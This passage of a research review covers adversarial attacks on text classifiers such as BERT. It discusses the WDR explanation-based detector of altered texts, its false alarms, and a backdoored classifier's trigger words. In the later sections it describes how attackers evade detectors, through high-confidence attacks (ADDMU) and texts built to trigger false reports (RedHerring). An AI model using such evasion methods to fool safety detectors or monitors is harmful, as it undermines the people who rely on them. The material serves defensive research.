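Cresswell argues that each property can damage the other. Adversarial training changes the features a model learns. In images, the new features are often easier for people to interpret, but Cresswell says this does not hold for other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. His evidence for this is weak. For data other than images, he cites a 2017 attack on reading-comprehension systems and a 2018 attack on speech recognition, neither of which examines how adversarial training affects explanations. For reduced faithfulness, he cites a 2025 paper on convolutional networks. The falls in tau for BERT and DeBERTa would be better evidence for text, though they concern consistency rather than faithfulness.

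In the other direction, Cresswell cites unstable explanations and attacks that make LIME misleading. These are weaknesses in the explanations and do not make the predictions less robust. Explanations conflict with robustness more directly when they guide attacks, as in Dynamic Deceptor.

Robustness also conflicts with short explanations. Suppose two classifiers both give a review a score of 2.0. Classifier A's score comes entirely from one word, while classifier B's comes from ten words that contribute 0.2 each. An attacker who deletes one word can reduce A's score to zero and change its answer, but can only reduce B's to 1.8. Highlighting one word explains all of A's score but only a tenth of B's. B is therefore more robust, but an auditor who reads only the top few words learns less about it. Crothers and colleagues accordingly advise developers to consider whether relying on very few words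 is desirable.

### Which version of the link holds for text

The evidence suggests that developers can improve a text classifier's robustness and some measures of explanation together if they train for both, as FLAT does for consistency. It also shows that a more robust classifier does not automatically have better explanations. REGEX suggests that robustness training can also make some explanations more faithful, but that result depends on comparing masking scores between classifiers.

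The kind of robustness probably matters more than the amount. Suppose a developer swaps directors' names in copies of the reviews, so that "Spielberg" appears in as many unfavourable reviews as favourable ones, and trains the toy classifier on them. The name's weight should then fall towards zero, so the classifier becomes robust to changes of name and a faithful explanation no longer highlights the name. Training on synonyms for "wonderful" would leave the weight of "Spielberg" largely unchanged. AT-BMC's altered texts include changes of name, so its training may have improved the classifier's grounds, but F1 could not show this.

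It is unknown whether these findings apply to large language models. The largest model in these text experiments was RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, and Li and colleagues left models such as GPT-3 to future work. Many developers prompt a large model without retraining it, and they would benefit from knowing whether the more robust of two available models also gives more informative reasons. None of these experiments made that comparison.

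Planted shortcuts would be a better test for models of any size that a developer can fine-tune. A researcher could plant the same shortcut in the training data of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, check that both rely on it equally, and compare how high each explanation method ranks the shortcut for the two classifiers. The result would not depend on how each classifier reacts to masked text.

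## Using explanations to detect adversarial texts

Explanations can also help protect a classifier without making it more robust, by showing which incoming texts someone has altered. An attack such as TextFooler is designed to change few words, so the new label should depend heavily on the words it puts in. If it does, an altered text should have an unusual pattern of word scores, which a second model, the detector, could learn to recognise.

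Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built such a detector from word omission. Their program replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measures how far the predicted class still leads its closest rival. If y* is the label of the full text x, and f_y is the score of class y before the softmax, then

WDR(i) = f_y*(x without word i) − max over y ≠ y* of f_y(x without word i).

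WDR stands for "word-level differential reaction". A negative value means that removing word i changes the label.

In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. The table shows the lead of the predicted class:

| Word removed | Original, labelled negative | Altered, labelled positive |
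|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The original review stays negative even without its most damning word. In the altered review, removing either substitute brings back the old label.

The program then sorts the scores and adds zeros until every list has the same length. The detector receives only these numbers, not the words or their positions, so it can work with classifiers that cover different subjects and have different numbers of classes. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 original film reviews and 1,500 altered ones. They tried six kinds of model as the detector, and all did about equally well. They chose XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

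### Detection on unfamiliar attacks and classifiers

The detector was trained on PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, with DistilBERT as the classifier. Mosca and colleagues then changed the classifier, the texts or the attack without retraining the detector. The table compares their detector with FGWS, an earlier one that replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. F1 is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

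| What changed | Altered texts caught | F1 | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| Classifier: BERT | 92.5% | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Classifier: LSTM | 86.8% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Texts: AG News | 96.1% | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| Texts: Rotten Tomatoes | 85.1% | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Attack: TextFooler | 97.3% | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| Attack: BAE | 96.3% | 88.0 | 65.6 |

The detector transfers well except to Rotten Tomatoes, a set of very short film reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only a few relevant words, so the classifier's prediction can depend as heavily on one word in an unaltered review as in an altered one.

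Later tests by other researchers gave similar results. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) trained a WDR detector for each dataset and tested it on equal numbers of originals and PWWS rewrites, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Depending on the classifier, the detector's accuracy was 92% to 94% on AG News and 80% to 88% on IMDB, but 56% to 81% on Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, where texts average about 20 words. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) let each detector wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts. At that setting, WDR caught 91% to 100% of altered texts from four attacks, but the tests used only AG News, IMDB and Yelp, which have longer texts.

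All of the attacks in these tests, including the unfamiliar ones, replace individual words. Dynamic Deceptor instead rewrites whole messages, so there may be no single word whose removal restores the original label. WDR also needs the classifier's scores, so it does not work with a service that returns only a label.

### Detectors built on other explanations

Mosca and colleagues cite earlier work that detected altered images from patterns in their Shapley values. For text, Shapley values have an advantage over WDR when an attack inserts two words that are each enough to cause the wrong label, like "prize" and "winner" in the spam filter. Both words stand out in the Shapley values, while WDR misses them. But an honest review with two strong words of praise would produce the same Shapley pattern. Shapley values also take many more queries than WDR.

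Wang and Jia tested how well explanations identify altered words. On IMDB, they used a classifier with a planted backdoor, which makes it give a chosen label when a text contains a trigger word. The five highest-ranked words included 89% of the triggers with EnsembleSHAP and 49% with Shapley values. The comparison is unfair to Shapley values because, to save time, they were computed for the underlying classifier rather than the voting classifier that the trigger had fooled. Finding the trigger in an altered text is also a different task from deciding whether a text is altered. The result therefore doesn't show whether a detector trained on Shapley values would do better or worse than WDR.

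*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) combines attention, integrated gradients and word frequency in one detector. The detector's median F-score was 92% over four datasets and seven attacks, some of which changed single characters. The program then replaces the suspicious words, which raised the classifiers' median accuracy on altered texts from zero to 93%. It refers difficult cases to a security analyst. FGWS shows that word frequency alone is a good signal, so it is unclear how much the explanations contribute.

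### Attack and detector use the same scores

WDR requires almost the same queries as the word ranking that TextFooler starts with. In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) note that several current attacks rank words simply by omitting them. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes an attack that ranks them with LIME instead.

However, the attacker's scores are for the original label, while the detector receives only the altered text and its new label. Zhu and colleagues argue that this mismatch weakens any detector that looks for important words. The toy classifier, for example, has two classes, so the lead of "positive" is the score s and the lead of "negative" is −s.

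| Review | Label | WDR scores, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| a wonderful if slow film (original) | positive | −0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 |
| a superb if slow film (altered) | negative | −0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 |

Both reviews have a negative score, and the original has the lower one, so a detector that looked for negative scores would rank the original as more suspicious. In the altered review, the negative score belongs to "slow", which the attack did not change. The attack succeeded by removing support for "positive". WDR works better when the new words support the wrong label, as "tough" and "silly" did.

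The original looks suspicious because it lies close to the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. An ordinary text can also look altered when the classifier relies on a shortcut. The toy classifier labels "a dull Spielberg film" positive, and removing the name gives a WDR score of −1.0. Flagging the sentence is a false alarm if a critic wrote it, but correct if an attacker replaced another director's name with "Spielberg". The text is identical in both cases, so no detector that uses only the text and the classifier's output can tell them apart. The flag is useful to an auditor either way, because it exposes the classifier's reliance on the name.

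Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes. Masking more words should catch attacks that change several words, but it also hid the opinion words in ordinary reviews and caused many false alarms.

RTD-Guard detects adversarial texts without using explanations of the classifier. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that a program has replaced, to find the five words that fit their context worst. It then masks them and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. In its developers' comparison, RTD-Guard matched or beat every other detector, including WDR, in 11 of 12 combinations of texts and attacks. It queries the classifier twice per text and took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, while WDR took 384 seconds. This suggests that a word's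 poor fit with its context is a better sign of substitution than its importance to the classifier.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests use about as many altered texts as original ones. In a real stream of reviews or comments, attacks may be rare, and then even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches. If π is the share of texts that someone has altered, r the share of altered texts that the detector catches, and a the share of ordinary texts that it flags, then

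share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

At the normal setting, Mosca and colleagues' detector caught 95.2% of altered IMDB reviews and flagged 10.5% of originals. For 10,000 texts, these rates give:

| Altered texts | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,760 | 525 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 952 | 945 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,040 | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,049 | 0.9% |

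If one text in a hundred is an attack, a moderator would have to read about twelve flagged texts to find an attack. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.5% to just under 1%. False alarms are more common on short texts. Rusert's results imply that WDR flagged between 23% and 45% of unaltered texts from Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2.

Mosca and colleagues suggest a more sensitive setting for cases where a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. That setting catches 98.4% of altered texts but flags 17.7% of originals. With 100 attacks among 10,000 texts, it would catch about three more attacks than the less sensitive setting but raise over 700 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable in a system that screens threats, but hardly in one that screens film reviews.

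A website can improve the odds that a flagged text is adversarial by checking only some of its texts. In the arrangement Rusert describes, the detector checks only posts that the classifier has already accepted, and a moderator reads those it flags. This saves work on posts that the classifier blocks anyway, though most accepted posts will still be ordinary.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

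Most of these tests use attacks that try to fool the classifier but don't try to evade the detector. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that their method could prompt new attacks that spread their effect over more words, and they left it to future work to test the detector against attackers who know about it.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ADDMU* that some detectors identify adversarial texts mainly by their closeness to the classifier's decision boundary. The texts are close to it because an attack normally stops as soon as the label changes. They let the attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a high probability, at least 0.9 on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news. People rated the resulting texts almost as close in meaning to the originals as those from ordinary attacks.

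One of the leading detectors, RDE, checks whether a text's internal vector is typical of its class. On the more confident attacks, its F1 fell to between 31 and 48, which corresponds to catching roughly 20% to 35% of the altered texts. That is better than chance but of little use as a defence. Yin and colleagues are too harsh in calling it worse than random guessing, which they say scores 50. They had limited false alarms to 10% of ordinary texts, and flagging a random 10% of all texts would give an F1 of only 17.

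WDR, which Yin and colleagues did not test, has a related weakness. If an attack makes enough substitutions to put the wrong label's score well above the others, removing any one substituted word may no longer restore the original label, in which case the negative scores disappear.

An attacker can also try to make moderators distrust the detector by triggering many false reports. Rusert altered texts so that the detector would report an attack while the classifier still gave the right label. WDR's accuracy on these texts was 39 percentage points lower on average than on the unaltered versions, and on Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 it fell to between 5% and 16%. Three people who judged a sample agreed with the detector on 41% of the altered texts, compared with 87% of the unaltered ones.

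Rusert proposes ignoring a detector's flag when the classifier is very confident, because ordinary attacks usually leave the classifier unsure. On AG News, this raised the accuracy of FGWS on the misleading texts from 35% to 83% but lowered its accuracy on PWWS attacks from 97% to 89%. It would also let through the high-confidence attacks that Yin and colleagues constructed.

### Turning explained errors into training texts

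Explanations may be more useful for choosing what to train on. Bayer and colleagues start from the classifier's mistakes:

1. Run the classifier on labelled texts that it did not train on, and collect its errors.
2. Use LIME to find the word that contributed most to each wrong label.
3. Optionally, discard words that also support correct predictions, since these may be valid reasons.
4. Put each remaining word at the front of correctly classified texts, and keep the texts whose predicted label changes.
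5. Retrain the classifier with these texts and their original labels.

They tested DistilBERT on Adversarial GLUE, a collection of altered texts that people have checked. The table gives its accuracy on four tasks after ordinary training, after training on texts from this method without the filter in step 3, and after training on texts from BAE, which does not use LIME or SHAP.

| Task | Ordinary | LIME | SHAP | BAE |
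|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 32.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 55.1% | 78.2% | 56.4% | 74.4% |
| Inference (RTE) | 58.0% | 80.3% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 59.5% | 65.5% | 50.7% | 56.8% |

The largest gain was 23 points, on duplicate questions, but BAE gained 19 points on the same task, and the accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 78 pairs. The result on RTE is better evidence for using explanations, because LIME raised accuracy by 22 points while BAE lowered it. The explanation method also matters, since SHAP did worse than ordinary training on two of the four tasks.

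Some of the added texts probably had wrong labels. Putting "enjoy" in front of "but it could have been worse", for example, makes a negative fragment sound favourable. Two people agreed with the intended label for 75% of the altered film reviews and 88% of the originals. Those altered reviews had passed the filter, so the labels on the unfiltered texts used for the LIME results may have been less accurate.

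The method also exposed patterns in the training data. In the SST-2 film reviews, "strain" occurred in 70 negative training texts and 36 positive ones, and adding it to favourable reviews changed the classifier's prediction to negative for 1,511 of them. "Provides" occurred in 3 negative texts and 63 positive ones. Bayer and colleagues regard such words as neutral. This is convincing for "provides" but not for "pedestrian", which is also on their list and means "dull" in a film review.

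The ordinary SST-2 validation set had the same imbalance. All three of its texts with "strain" were negative and all three with "provides" were positive, so dropping these words could not improve a classifier's accuracy on this set. In a separate run with the filter, accuracy on it barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.3%.
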